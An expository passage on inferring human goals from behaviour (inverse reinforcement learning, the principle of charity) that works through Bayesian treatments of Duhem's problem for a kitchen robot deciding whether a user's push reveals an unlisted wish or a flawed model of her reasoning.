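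*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that no normalisation is needed to compare ways of behaving in the same environment, so a wrong anchor does no harm for that purpose. This may help explain why inverse reinforcement learning does well in some large applications. Rawat and Rust cite a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They also warn that a car whose reward function mixes preferences with the dynamics of city traffic may drive badly in the country.

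The discount factor is no safer to assume. In *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), Abbring and Daljord note that, by Magnac and Thesmar's result, choice data cannot falsify these models unless the researcher adds an exclusion restriction. Such a restriction names something that affects a person's future but not their current reward. For example, news that a café will close next month doesn't change how today's coffee tastes. With restrictions like this, the data can usually narrow the discount factor γ to a finite set of values. *Determining Consumers Discount Rates with Field Studies* used a change in mobile phone tariffs to estimate a weekly discount factor of 0.90, lower than researchers typically assume. At that rate, a cost a year away counts for about 0.4 per cent of what it would count for today. A learner that assumed these customers were patient would conclude that they hardly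 cared about later costs, when they did care but discounted those costs steeply.

### Measuring beliefs separately

The assumption that people's beliefs are accurate, which economists call rational expectations, is often the least plausible one. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, shows what depends on it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and both players get nothing if the other refuses. Experimenters have often taken even splits as evidence that people value fairness. Manski works out the best offer for a selfish proposer, who wants to maximise their own payoff, and for a fair one, who wants the product of the two payoffs to be as large as possible. With ten dollars to divide, the offers are:

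| What the proposer expects | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Chance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Chance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. An observer who knew what each proposer expected could infer motives much more reliably. In the top row, for example, the observer could tell the motive from the offer.

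Manski finds the same confusion in studies of education. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Researchers also can't reasonably assume that these estimates are correct, because young people face the same inference problem as labour economists, who have better data and still disagree.

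Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. He found little evidence to support economists' long-standing distrust of such answers. Survey respondents answer questions about percentages as willingly as vaguer ones, and they use the whole scale, mostly rounding to the nearest five. Researchers can also test whether a person's percentages obey the laws of probability, which they can't do with phrases like "fairly likely". In the kitchen example, this would mean asking the woman how likely she thought the cup was to hit the lamp. If she says 70 per cent, the robot can infer much less from her push about how high she likes her cups.

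The robot still needs an assumption about how her answer relates to what she believes. Comparing her stated probabilities with what later happens shows whether her beliefs are accurate, not whether she reported them faithfully. If she justifies a clumsy shove by saying afterwards that the risk was 70 per cent, the robot will blame the slip on a false belief. Even if the robot knows her beliefs, it can't rule out faulty reasoning, because she could hold correct beliefs and act on them badly.

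When the goal is beyond serious doubt, one can reverse the inference by fixing the reward function and inferring beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The study used the players' choice of serves to infer what they believed about their chances, and attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs.

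### Calibrating on tasks with a known reward

If a learner can watch people where their goals are known, it can learn how they fall short and apply that knowledge where their goals are unknown. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that held a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged how often a move would go wrong. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner trained a neural network to imitate the planning in 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then worked backwards through the network to infer the rewards for 1,000 more. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using them.

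| Human model | Share of reward, average over all demonstrators | Share of reward, noisy demonstrator without other biases | Correct predictions of that demonstrator's actions in new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 8.5% | 56.7% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Learn it from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.4% | 60.9% |
| Learn it without known rewards, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 91.3% | 60.8% |
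| Learn it without known rewards, starting from nothing | 2.6% | 2.6% | 67.1% |

Learning the human model worked better than assuming a wrong one, but Shah and colleagues were not enthusiastic, because a neural network imitates planning only roughly. When demonstrators planned perfectly, exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward and the learned planner 86.9 per cent. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the model. That seems too harsh given their own figures. The exact method, which assumed perfect planning, averaged only 71.9 per cent across all the demonstrators because it handled noise very badly.

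Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. Their network learns to predict the reward of any state from a person's movements, using training examples in which both the movements and the rewards are known. They prove that with unlimited data and under some technical conditions, its predictions approach the average reward function that a perfect Bayesian would infer from the same movements. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator. In simulated robot tasks, the gestures only reached towards the goal, but the network learned to reward picking up an object and placing it. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, against 90 per cent with the true rewards.

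Some of its scripted demonstrators were systematically wrong, reaching for a point offset from the real goal or, in the extreme case, for the goal's mirror image. The method coped with this better than with heavy random noise, because a consistent mistake still carries information about the goal. The known rewards revealed that these demonstrators always went the wrong way, which their behaviour alone could not have shown. But the method needed many reward labels. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the method made almost no progress on picking and placing from the hardest type of demonstration.

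Both methods assume that people's errors carry over from one setting to another. Shah and colleagues require people to plan in the same way in similar environments, which they admit is a strong assumption, since people probably have habits of thought specific to particular domains. Schwarzer and colleagues require the behaviour in use to come from the same distribution as the behaviour in training. Neither experiment tested these assumptions on real people or new kinds of task, because the demonstrators were programs and the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. Real biases may be much less uniform. The anchoring bias, for example, seems to vary with the product.

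A weaker form of the impossibility theorem applies here too. A planner that is sensible on every calibration task and perverse on all others fits the calibration data perfectly. To exclude it, designers must assume that people's errors follow the same pattern across tasks. This assumption is more like ordinary induction than like guessing what someone wants, and designers can test it in part. They can calibrate on card games and delivery routes, then see whether the learned errors predict behaviour in a third kind of task whose reward they also know. Success would support the assumption, but only for tasks with known rewards, which are unusual. Those tasks tend to have scores or prizes, while people want a household robot's help with things like tidiness and comfort, which usually have neither. Even the "known" rewards are partly assumed. Someone playing for points may also want to finish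 early or please the experimenter, which raises the same dispute over payoffs that Smith describes in experimental economics.

### Assuming that the person is largely sensible

A version of this problem arises in interpreting speech. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson imagines a ketch sailing past while a companion admires the handsome yawl. (Both are two-masted sailing boats.) The companion may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. His remark depends on both his beliefs and what he means by his words, so it does not show which explanation is right. Davidson's answer is the principle of charity, which is to interpret people as right about most things and identify their errors against that background.

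David Lewis extended the question to desires in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis proposed several constraints, two of which matter here. The rationalisation principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of the principle of charity requires that they make sense for someone with Karl's history, so they should be roughly those the interpreter would have had in his place.

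The robot needs both. Used alone, the rationalisation principle would favour the greedy pair from the impossibility theorem, on which the woman never errs. Only a constraint on what people want can exclude that pair. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with a numerical version of charity. It sets a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible score, and keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. If a woman who likes low cups carries seven out of ten low, she falls 3 short, so a limit of 4 keeps her true reward function and excludes its opposite, but a limit of 2 would exclude the true one too. A reward function that scores everything equally passes any limit, because nobody can fall short of the best score under it.

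Shah and colleagues' results show how much even a rough form of charity helps. In the last two rows of their table, the learner had no known rewards, so it had to infer the planner and the rewards together. When it started from a perfect planner and adjusted from there, it recovered 86.4 per cent of the reward. Without that start it recovered almost nothing, even though it predicted the noisy demonstrator's actions better than any other method in the table.

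Davidson and Lewis justify such a principle as part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. If the woman spent her whole life working against some supposed want for high cups, calling it a want would be a misuse of the word. On this view, the pair with both signs flipped is not a rival theory about her. That seems a good reply to the most alarming part of the impossibility theorem, since designers hope to serve her wants in the ordinary sense of the word. It doesn't settle whether the constraints always leave a single answer. Lewis thought that if they ever allowed two quite different perfect interpretations, someone must have overlooked a constraint, but he presented this as a creed, without proof.

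One could also defend charity as an empirical generalisation, because people who reach for cups mostly end up holding them. But counting successes already requires knowing what people were trying to do. Tasks with known rewards help a little. So does research on biases, but the psychologists who discovered those biases usually assumed that their subjects preferred more money to less.

Charity also depends on somebody's standards. If the robot expects the woman to want what its designers would want in her place, it will treat an unusual wish as a mistake. Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), reduces this risk. Under it, the interpreter looks for an intelligible connection between a person's circumstances, beliefs and desires, and prefers to attribute an understandable error rather than an inexplicable truth. The woman's wish for a low cup becomes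 intelligible once the robot knows that she has dropped a cup before. Somebody still has to decide what counts as intelligible, and that decision is most likely to disadvantage the people whose wants are hardest to guess.

Even a fully justified principle of charity implies only that a person is right most of the time. A woman who is right nine times in ten satisfies it whether or not this particular push was a mistake. To judge the push, the robot has to compare how often she makes mistakes with how often she wants something it has not considered.

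## How does Bayes' theorem divide the blame?

The robot already uses Bayes' theorem to choose between objectives. It can also apply the theorem to F, the claim that some objective in its space describes what the woman wants, and to A, the claim that its human model is right. After the push, the robot can update the probability of each claim, so it doesn't have to blame only one.

### Four combinations, one of them impossible

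Let h be a hypothesis, a an auxiliary hypothesis, and e a piece of evidence that could not occur if both were true. Writing ¬ for "not", there are four combinations: h and a, h and ¬a, ¬h and a, ¬h and ¬a. Since h holds in two of them, its probability after e is

P(h | e) = P(h, a | e) + P(h, ¬a | e).

The first term is zero, because e rules out that combination. Bayes' theorem gives the other:

P(h | e) = P(e | h, ¬a) × P(h, ¬a) / P(e)

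The same steps for the auxiliary give

P(a | e) = P(e | ¬h, a) × P(¬h, a) / P(e).

P(e) is the sum of P(e | combination) × P(combination) over the three combinations that remain. So h keeps a high probability if "h is true and the auxiliary is false" was fairly likely beforehand and would have made e fairly likely. Nothing in the formulas marks one hypothesis as central. As Gershman notes, the probability calculus treats the two alike, and only their probabilities and likelihoods set them apart. (A likelihood is the probability of the evidence under a given hypothesis.)

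After e is observed, h and a cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The difference between that sum and 1 is the probability that both are false. If the probabilities started at 0.9 and 0.6, their sum must fall by at least 0.5.

### The Moon's acceleration

The standard example comes from astronomy. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, explains and extends a calculation he published in 1979. Over the centuries, the Moon has appeared to speed up in its orbit. Laplace derived an acceleration of the observed size from Newton's theory, and scientists regarded this as a triumph. Then Adams found a mathematical oversight in Laplace's work, and the corrected derivation accounted for only part of the acceleration.

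The prediction also relied on an auxiliary hypothesis, that tidal friction and similar influences do not change the Earth's rotation enough to matter. (If the Earth turns more slowly, days get longer and the Moon moves farther along its orbit each day.) Dorling estimated that a scientist of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, and treated the two as independent.

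| Newton's theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Likelihood of the observed acceleration | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.02006. The posterior probability of Newton's theory is therefore 0.018 / 0.02006, or about 0.897, and that of the auxiliary is 0.003. Almost all the probability lost was the auxiliary's. Scientists reached the same conclusion. In 1879, George Darwin wrote in *On the secular effects of tidal friction* that Delaunay had proposed the tides as the cause about fifteen years earlier, and that astronomers had generally accepted their influence since.

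The 1/20 is Dorling's figure for the chance that some unknown influence would produce an effect with the right sign and within 10 per cent of the right size. It appears in every nonzero row, so it cancels out, leaving a factor of 1/50 in the third row. This is Dorling's estimate of the share of the probability of Newton's rivals that belonged to theories implying such an effect at all. Most serious rivals implied no long-term speeding-up. Some theories in which gravity takes time to travel implied one that was far too large.

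Newton's theory escaped blame mainly because its rivals could not explain the Moon either. On rechecking, Dorling found that the theory's higher starting probability, which he had at first thought was part of the reason, mattered much less than the 1/50. If the auxiliary starts at 0.99, it falls to 0.165, while the theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.75. Even if the theory starts at only 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory ends at 0.56 and the auxiliary at 0.07.

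Dorling thinks the social sciences are usually different. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. According to Dorling, practically every rival theory would have led people to expect the actual rise, so Marx could not save his theory by blaming an auxiliary.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method to a chemical example in their book *Scientific Reasoning* (1989), which *The Duhem Problem* (2018) retells. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists had measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout blamed the measurements. Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis an initial probability of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6. Given the chlorine result, these fell to 0.878 and 0.073. When they started the hypothesis at 0.7, the results were 0.65 and 0.21.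 *The Duhem Problem* objects that 0.9 may suit English chemists in the early years, but chemists on the Continent were always sceptical.

Both sets of results follow if the figure of 35.83 was twice as likely under Prout's hypothesis with poor measurements as under either of the other two combinations. On that assumption, the higher prior gives a probability of about 5 per cent that the hypothesis and the measurements were both wrong. In fact both were wrong, since chlorine atoms weigh on average about 35.2 times as much as hydrogen atoms. Howson and Urbach wanted to show that Prout's reaction was rational, which it could be even if it was mistaken.

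### The cup

The kitchen robot can do the same calculation for the woman's push. Suppose F has a prior probability of 0.9 and A, the claim that the human model is accurate enough for this kind of push, has a prior of 0.6, independently of F. If both are true, the likelihood of the push is 0, rounded down from the Boltzmann model's maximum of 1 in 400 at β = 3. If F is true but A is false, her objective is in the space but she reasons in a way the model doesn't cover, and the likelihood is 0.05. If F is false and A is true, her objective is missing from the space, and the likelihood is 0.4. If both are false, it is 0.05.

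| F | A | Prior | Likelihood of the push | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.41 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.55 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The probability of F has fallen from 0.9 to 0.41 and that of A only from 0.6 to 0.55, so most of the blame falls on the objective space. This hardly changes if we assume that, when both are true, the probability of what the woman did is 1 in 400 instead of 0. F then ends at 0.43 and A at 0.56, with a 3 per cent chance that both are true and she did something improbable.

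The priors are the same as in Dorling's example, and so are both of the likelihoods of one in twenty. All that differs is the likelihood in the third row, which was 1/1,000 for the Moon and is 0.4 for the cup. Changing it while holding everything else fixed gives:

| Likelihood of the push if F is false and A is true | F after the push | A after the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (as for the Moon) | 0.90 | 0.003 |
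| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

At 0.4, the robot should suspect that the woman wants something it cannot represent. At 0.04, F is 0.80 and A is 0.11, so the robot should instead conclude that she probably made a mistake of some kind and keep its objectives.

### Wishes that nobody listed

The robot therefore needs to know whether this likelihood is nearer to 0.4 or to 0.04, and it has no good way to find out. If F is false, the woman wants something outside the objective space. She might want the cup low, or want to keep the arm out of the sunlight, or be trying to wake the cat. The likelihood is an average over all such wishes:

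P(push | ¬F, A) = sum of P(push | wish, A) × P(wish | ¬F) over every wish outside the space

The first factor is easy to calculate for any particular wish. If the person wants a low cup, the Boltzmann model with β = 3 gives the push a probability of 99.8 per cent. The second factor is that wish's share of all the unlisted wishes. If wishes that would make someone push the arm down account for 40 per cent of the total, the average is about 0.4. If they account for 4 per cent, it is about 0.04. But the robot cannot list these wishes, let alone assign shares to them. If its designers added the low cup to the objective space, the robot could include it in the calculation, but ¬F would still cover everything else they had not thought of.

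Dorling faced the same difficulty, since the 1/50 has to allow for theories that nobody had proposed. But he could survey the serious rivals to Newton's theory and explain why most of them failed, and there is no comparable survey of what people might want in a kitchen. The cup case also resembles Dorling's social science cases, because anyone who sees the push can immediately think of a wish that would explain it. Being able to do so is a poor reason to assign a high likelihood, since a wish invented after seeing the push is bound to fit it and may have been very improbable beforehand.

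Designers could adopt a default rule, but the verdict depends on the rule. One rule treats all possible acts as equally likely when the woman's wish is unknown. If the robot counts two acts, pushing down and leaving the arm alone, the likelihood of her push is 0.5, and F ends at 0.36 and A at 0.60. If it counts twenty directions in which she could push, the likelihood of the same push is 0.05, and F ends at 0.78 and A at 0.13.

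Another rule assumes that the unlisted wishes make the push as likely, on average, as the listed ones do. The two objectives in the robot's space give the push an average probability of about 0.1 per cent, so this rule leaves F at 0.90 and puts almost no blame on the objective space. But it disregards the possibility at issue, that unlisted wishes lead to different pushes. Gershman's version of the Bayesian analysis, which follows the philosopher Michael Strevens, gives the evidence a likelihood of 1 under every combination except h and a. The combinations with equal likelihoods keep their prior proportions, so F would end at 0.78 and A at 0.13.

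Past cases are a more promising source for the number. Engineers could collect cases in which a person turned out to want something outside the space, and count how often that person had pushed the arm down. The count would still leave out wishes that no one has yet identified, which are the ones a robot is most likely to misread.

### If the human model is wrong

¬A is also open-ended, since it covers every way of reasoning that the Boltzmann model leaves out. But designers know more about this part of the calculation because they can observe people doing tasks with known goals. For example, they can film people guiding a jointed arm towards a marked target and count how often the arm ends up too low.

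The kind of mistake matters as well as its frequency, and a surprising push can make F more probable. Suppose the human model predicts that someone who cares about the laptop will nudge the arm gently away from it. Instead, the woman shoves the arm away so hard that the cup spills. Her push is harder than predicted, but it is in the direction that one of the robot's listed objectives would favour. If a person with a listed objective and poor control of the arm would do this 30 per cent of the time, and a person whose objective is missing would do it 2 per cent of the time, then F rises from 0.90 to 0.98 and A falls to 0.01.

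Dorling gives an example from physics. Einstein and de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and their result was off by a factor of 2. Nobody could find an error in the calculation or imagine a disturbance to explain the discrepancy. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support for the currents, because without them there was hardly any reason to expect such a result. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

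A second downward push is evidence against a mistake only to the extent that people's mistakes vary from one push to the next. Suppose that 40 per cent of the unlisted wishes make a downward push practically certain every time and the rest practically exclude it. The woman pushes down again. If her mistakes are independent, the likelihood of two in a row is only 0.05 × 0.05, so F drops to 0.04 and A rises to 0.96. But if someone who misjudges the arm once has a 90 per cent chance of misjudging it again, F is 0.39 and A is 0.57, almost where the first push left them.

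### Adding a doubt about the observation

So far the robot has taken for granted O, the claim that its observation assumptions hold. Let O have a prior of 0.98, independent of F and A. Suppose that if O is false, the robot would record a push like this one 10 per cent of the time, whatever the woman wants and however she reasons. In the version with a likelihood of 0.4, the push had a total probability of 0.044 on the assumption that O is true. So

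P(¬O | push) = (0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.044) = 0.002 / 0.0451, or about 4.4 per cent.

The probability of a fault in the observation has roughly doubled from 2 per cent, but is still small. F ends at 0.43 and A at 0.55, close to their values when a fault was not considered. In the version with 0.04, where the push is less likely under the remaining explanations, the probability of a fault rises to 8.4 per cent. The robot should trust its sensors less when the other explanations make what they recorded unlikely.

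The likelihood of 0.1 also averages over very different events, including a stumble, a blocked cupboard door and a faulty force sensor. The probability of some of these is easier to estimate than that of an unlisted wish. For example, a manufacturer can measure how often its sensors fail.

### Where the priors could come from

Dorling estimated his priors from how scientists of the period would have bet, had someone forced them to. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, points out that a scientist with the same degrees of belief, but with the theory and auxiliary exchanged, would have blamed Newton. Dorling's own safeguard was to vary the numbers within the range of his uncertainty and check that the verdict stayed the same. The verdict on the Moon passes this check, but the one on the cup does not:

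| Change to the version with a likelihood of 0.4 | F after the push | A after the push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| A starts at 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| A starts at 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| F starts at 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The robot's makers could base the prior for F on the robot's record. If 10 of its first 100 users turned out to want something it could not represent, 0.9 would be a natural starting value. This probably makes F look too good, because any case where the robot mistook such a wish for clumsiness and nobody noticed would count as a success for the objective space. The makers could base the prior for A on the share of people whose behaviour the Boltzmann model predicts well enough in tasks with known goals, provided that the result carries over to the kitchen.

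The result also depends on what exactly the hypotheses claim. If A meant that the Boltzmann model is exactly right, its prior would be near 0. Given the likelihoods in the cup example, the push would then leave F at 0.9, because it would be just as likely if the woman's objective were missing from the space. A robot that fully accounted for the flaws in its human model could therefore learn nothing from this push about the flaws in its objectives. Reading A as "accurate enough" avoids this, but somebody has to decide how accurate is enough, and the prior depends on that choice. Dorling concedes something similar about Newton's theory. In his view, whether a scientist gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 depends less on the scientist than on how one defines the theory's scope.

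### Why F and A are probably not independent

Dorling assumed that Newton's theory and the auxiliary were independent, and thought that defining the auxiliary carefully could make this true in realistic cases. Independence is plausible for the Moon, because whether the tides slow the Earth has little to do with whether Newton was right about gravity. It is less plausible for F and A, because both are about the same woman and a robot may have learned its objectives and its human model from the same feedback.

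Suppose the robot estimated β and the weights of her objective together from her earlier pushes. If she had wanted low cups all along, many of those pushes would have looked erratic under every objective in the space, and the robot would have attributed them to a low β. That β would be wrong because F was false. If F was true, the robot had a much better chance of estimating β correctly. A is therefore more probable when F is true than when F is false.

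Suppose A has a probability of 0.65 if F is true and 0.15 if F is false. The overall priors are still 0.9 for F and 0.6 for A, since 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6. With the same likelihoods as in the first version, including the 0.4, the probabilities after the push are 0.61 for F and 0.23 for A, instead of 0.41 and 0.55. This dependence alone has moved most of the blame from the objective space to the human model. It has also raised the probability that both are wrong from about 5 per cent to 16.

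Even if F and A were independent before the push, they no longer are, because the push ruled out that both are true. If a robot kept only their separate probabilities, 0.41 and 0.55, and multiplied them before the next push, it would give a probability of 22 per cent to the combination it had just ruled out. To avoid this, it has to keep the probabilities of all four combinations, or of all eight if it also doubts what it observed.

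## Does the Bayesian division of blame rest on more than prior opinion?

When the woman pushed the arm down, Bayes' theorem assigned most of the blame to the robot's objective space, but different starting probabilities would have shifted it to the human model. If the calculation only restates the designers' prior opinions, it doesn't solve Duhem's problem. Bayesians disagree about how much more it does. Michael Strevens, a Bayesian, argued in 2001 that calculations like Dorling's beg the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution.

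### What the refutation does by itself

Evidence that refutes the conjunction of a hypothesis and an auxiliary can also bear on either of them separately. The ordinary posterior combines the two effects, so a sceptic can say that the separate effect alone determined the division of blame. Strevens illustrated this with an invented case about one Newstein, and a variant of the kitchen example shows it too. Suppose the camera shows that the woman was on the phone and facing the window when she pushed the arm. The push counts against "F and A" as before. But the phone call separately makes A doubtful, since people who aren't looking choose badly, and A would have lost probability even if she had moved the arm exactly as the robot expected.

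To isolate the refutation, Strevens worked out what a reasoner should believe after learning only that h and a are not both true. The result is his partial posterior, Q:

Q(h) = P(h, ¬a) / (1 − P(h, a)) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

With the priors from the cup example, F ends at 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46 = 0.78 and A at 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46 = 0.13. Gershman's version gave the same figures because it uses this formula. The assumption that the robot trusted less takes most of the blame, and some algebra shows that it always will:

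P(h) − Q(h) = (1 − P(h)) × P(h, a) / (1 − P(h, a))

The same equation holds for a, with a and h exchanged. The two equations differ only in the factor 1 − P(h), which becomes 1 − P(a), so each assumption loses probability in proportion to how much the robot doubted it beforehand. The robot doubted A four times as much as F (0.4 against 0.1), so A loses 0.47 and F loses 0.12.

Strevens therefore advised testing a hypothesis only with the most probable auxiliaries one can find. If A's probability had started at 0.95, the same refutation would have lowered F's from 0.9 to 0.31.

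### Eleven lottery tickets

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that the idealisation behind the formula is much stronger than it looks. If evidence acts on h and a only by refuting their conjunction, then

Q(h) − Q(a) = (P(h) − P(a)) / (1 − P(h, a)),

so whichever assumption was ahead before the evidence is still ahead after it. One could decide which to blame from the priors, without looking at what the evidence was.

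Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, recount the counterexample. Eleven lottery tickets have equal chances of winning. H is the claim that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 5 or ticket 11, and A is the claim that it is one of tickets 4 to 9. Each claim covers six tickets. E is the news that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. E rules out tickets 4 and 5, the only ones that would have made both claims true.

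| What one has learned | Tickets left | Probability of H | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1–11 | 6/11 (0.55) | 6/11 (0.55) |
| H and A are not both true | All except 4 and 5 | 4/9 (0.44) | 4/9 (0.44) |
| E | 1–3 and 6–9 | 3/7 (0.43) | 4/7 (0.57) |

Refuting the conjunction of H and A does not by itself distinguish between them. But E also rules out ticket 11, which would have made only H true, and ticket 10, which would have made neither true. A ends up more probable than it was at the start, even though E refuted its conjunction with H.

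The same thing happens with the cup. Leave aside the small chance that F and A are both false, and compare "only A is at fault" with "only F is at fault". The refutation sets the odds between them at 0.36 to 0.06, or 6 to 1, and the rest of the evidence then multiplies those odds by a ratio of likelihoods:

| Case | Odds after the refutation alone (auxiliary at fault : main hypothesis at fault) | Likelihood ratio | Final odds |
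|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 6 : 1 | 50 : 1 | 300 : 1 |
| The cup | 6 : 1 | 1 : 8 | 3 : 4 |

The priors are identical in the two rows, so they cannot explain why the verdicts differ. The refutation lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.13, and the remaining content of the push raises it back to 0.55.

Strevens replied in 2005 that Fitelson and Waterman had misinterpreted him. He said the formula was meant to measure only the part of the change in probability that is due to the refutation. On that reading, the lottery is not a counterexample. The middle row of the table shows the part due to the refutation, and the step from there to the last row shows the rest of the change. In a 2007 rejoinder, Fitelson and Waterman called this reply useful but said it did not address their most important worries, and they posed a revised challenge.

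Strevens's critics seem to be right in the robot's case, because a robot has to act on everything it has learned. Dietrich and Honenberger also think Strevens excludes too much relevant information, and *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a later comparison of the two Bayesian models, favors Dorling's. The partial posterior is still a useful check. If a robot's full calculation gives almost the same answer as Strevens's formula, the details of the push had almost no influence on it, and the robot is blaming the woman because its designers already distrusted their model of her.

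### Mayo's demand for separate tests

The likelihood ratio of 1 to 8 is more than prior opinion about F and A. But it depends on the probability of 0.4 assigned to the push under some unlisted wish, which nobody measured. Mayo thinks the Bayesian solution fails here because it replaces Duhem's question of which assumption is wrong with the question of which probabilities are right. She compares Dorling's calculation to a homework assignment in which the student knows the verdict and has to find numbers that produce it.

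Mayo gets support from Wesley Salmon, who wanted to use Bayes' theorem in the philosophy of science but thought it hopeless to estimate how probable the evidence would be if a theory were false, because that would require predicting the future course of science. Salmon was happier with priors, which he proposed to base on how often similar hypotheses had succeeded. The robot's makers could follow his proposal by counting how many users had turned out to want something the robot couldn't represent. Mayo objects that knowing that 60 per cent of similar hypotheses succeed doesn't tell us whether this one is correct, and that it is unclear which hypotheses count as similar. These objections seem less damaging for a robot than for a physicist. Nobody can say what the population of theories like Newton's would be, but a manufacturer may have thousands of users, and the rate among them is a sensible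 default for a user it knows nothing else about.

Mayo's other distinction is harder to answer. Having evidence that an auxiliary is false is different from having too little evidence to rule out that it is false. Dorling's calculation gave the auxiliary about the Earth's rotation a probability of 0.003, so a person who accepted it would be nearly certain that the auxiliary was false. In Mayo's view, the Moon's motion alone justified only the weaker conclusion that the auxiliary might be false. Nobody had tested it properly, so nobody could yet condemn Newton's theory. Blaming tidal friction would have required a severe test of the claim that it was responsible, meaning a test that the claim would very probably have failed if it were false.

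A severe test of the woman's control of the arm might have her set it at a marked height ten times. Suppose a person who fits the human model sets it too low one time in twenty. Such a person would set it too low on at least three of ten tries in only about 1 per cent of tests. If the woman sets it too low three times, the claim that she misjudges the arm more than the model allows has passed a fairly severe test, and no one had to state a prior for it. The result does not show that she misjudged the arm when she pushed the cup.

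Mayo's favourite example is the eclipse of 1919. One set of measurements disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun bends light, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Eddington was known to believe in Einstein's theory, which made its opponents more suspicious of him. The argument that mattered was an analysis of the data that pointed to the mirror as the cause, and its strength did not depend on anyone's opinion of relativity.

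In Strevens's formula, by contrast, the auxiliary's posterior probability depends heavily on the hypothesis's prior. If the prior for F is 0.99 rather than 0.9, the probability of A falls to 0.015 instead of 0.13, although the robot has learned nothing more about the woman. A Bayesian can defend this on the grounds that if one of two claims must be false, good evidence for one is evidence against the other. This defence works when the 0.99 comes from good evidence. When it only expresses the designers' confidence in their list of features, the robot is treating their confidence as evidence that the woman is incompetent.

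Mayo does not claim that an inquiry will always give us grounds for blaming something in particular. The lack of an answer is harder for a robot holding a cup to accept than for an astronomer, because the robot must soon do something with the cup.

### Comparing whole conjunctions

One can also do without priors by comparing how probable the evidence is under each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, gives the example of a patient who tests positive for tuberculosis. Two companies make test kits, one in Madison and one in Middleton, and the doctor doesn't know whose kit this is. A positive result has these probabilities:

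| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has tuberculosis | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Patient does not | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The result favours the hypothesis that the patient has tuberculosis, whichever kit was used, by about 500 to 1 for the Madison kit and 200 to 1 for the Middleton kit. Which kit it favours depends on whether the patient is ill. It favours Madison by a negligible 997 to 990 if the patient has tuberculosis, and Middleton by 5 to 2 if not. The same result is therefore strong evidence about the hypothesis but hardly any evidence about the auxiliary assumption of which kit was used. Sober concludes that holism is false if it means that evidence about a conjunction must affect both members alike.

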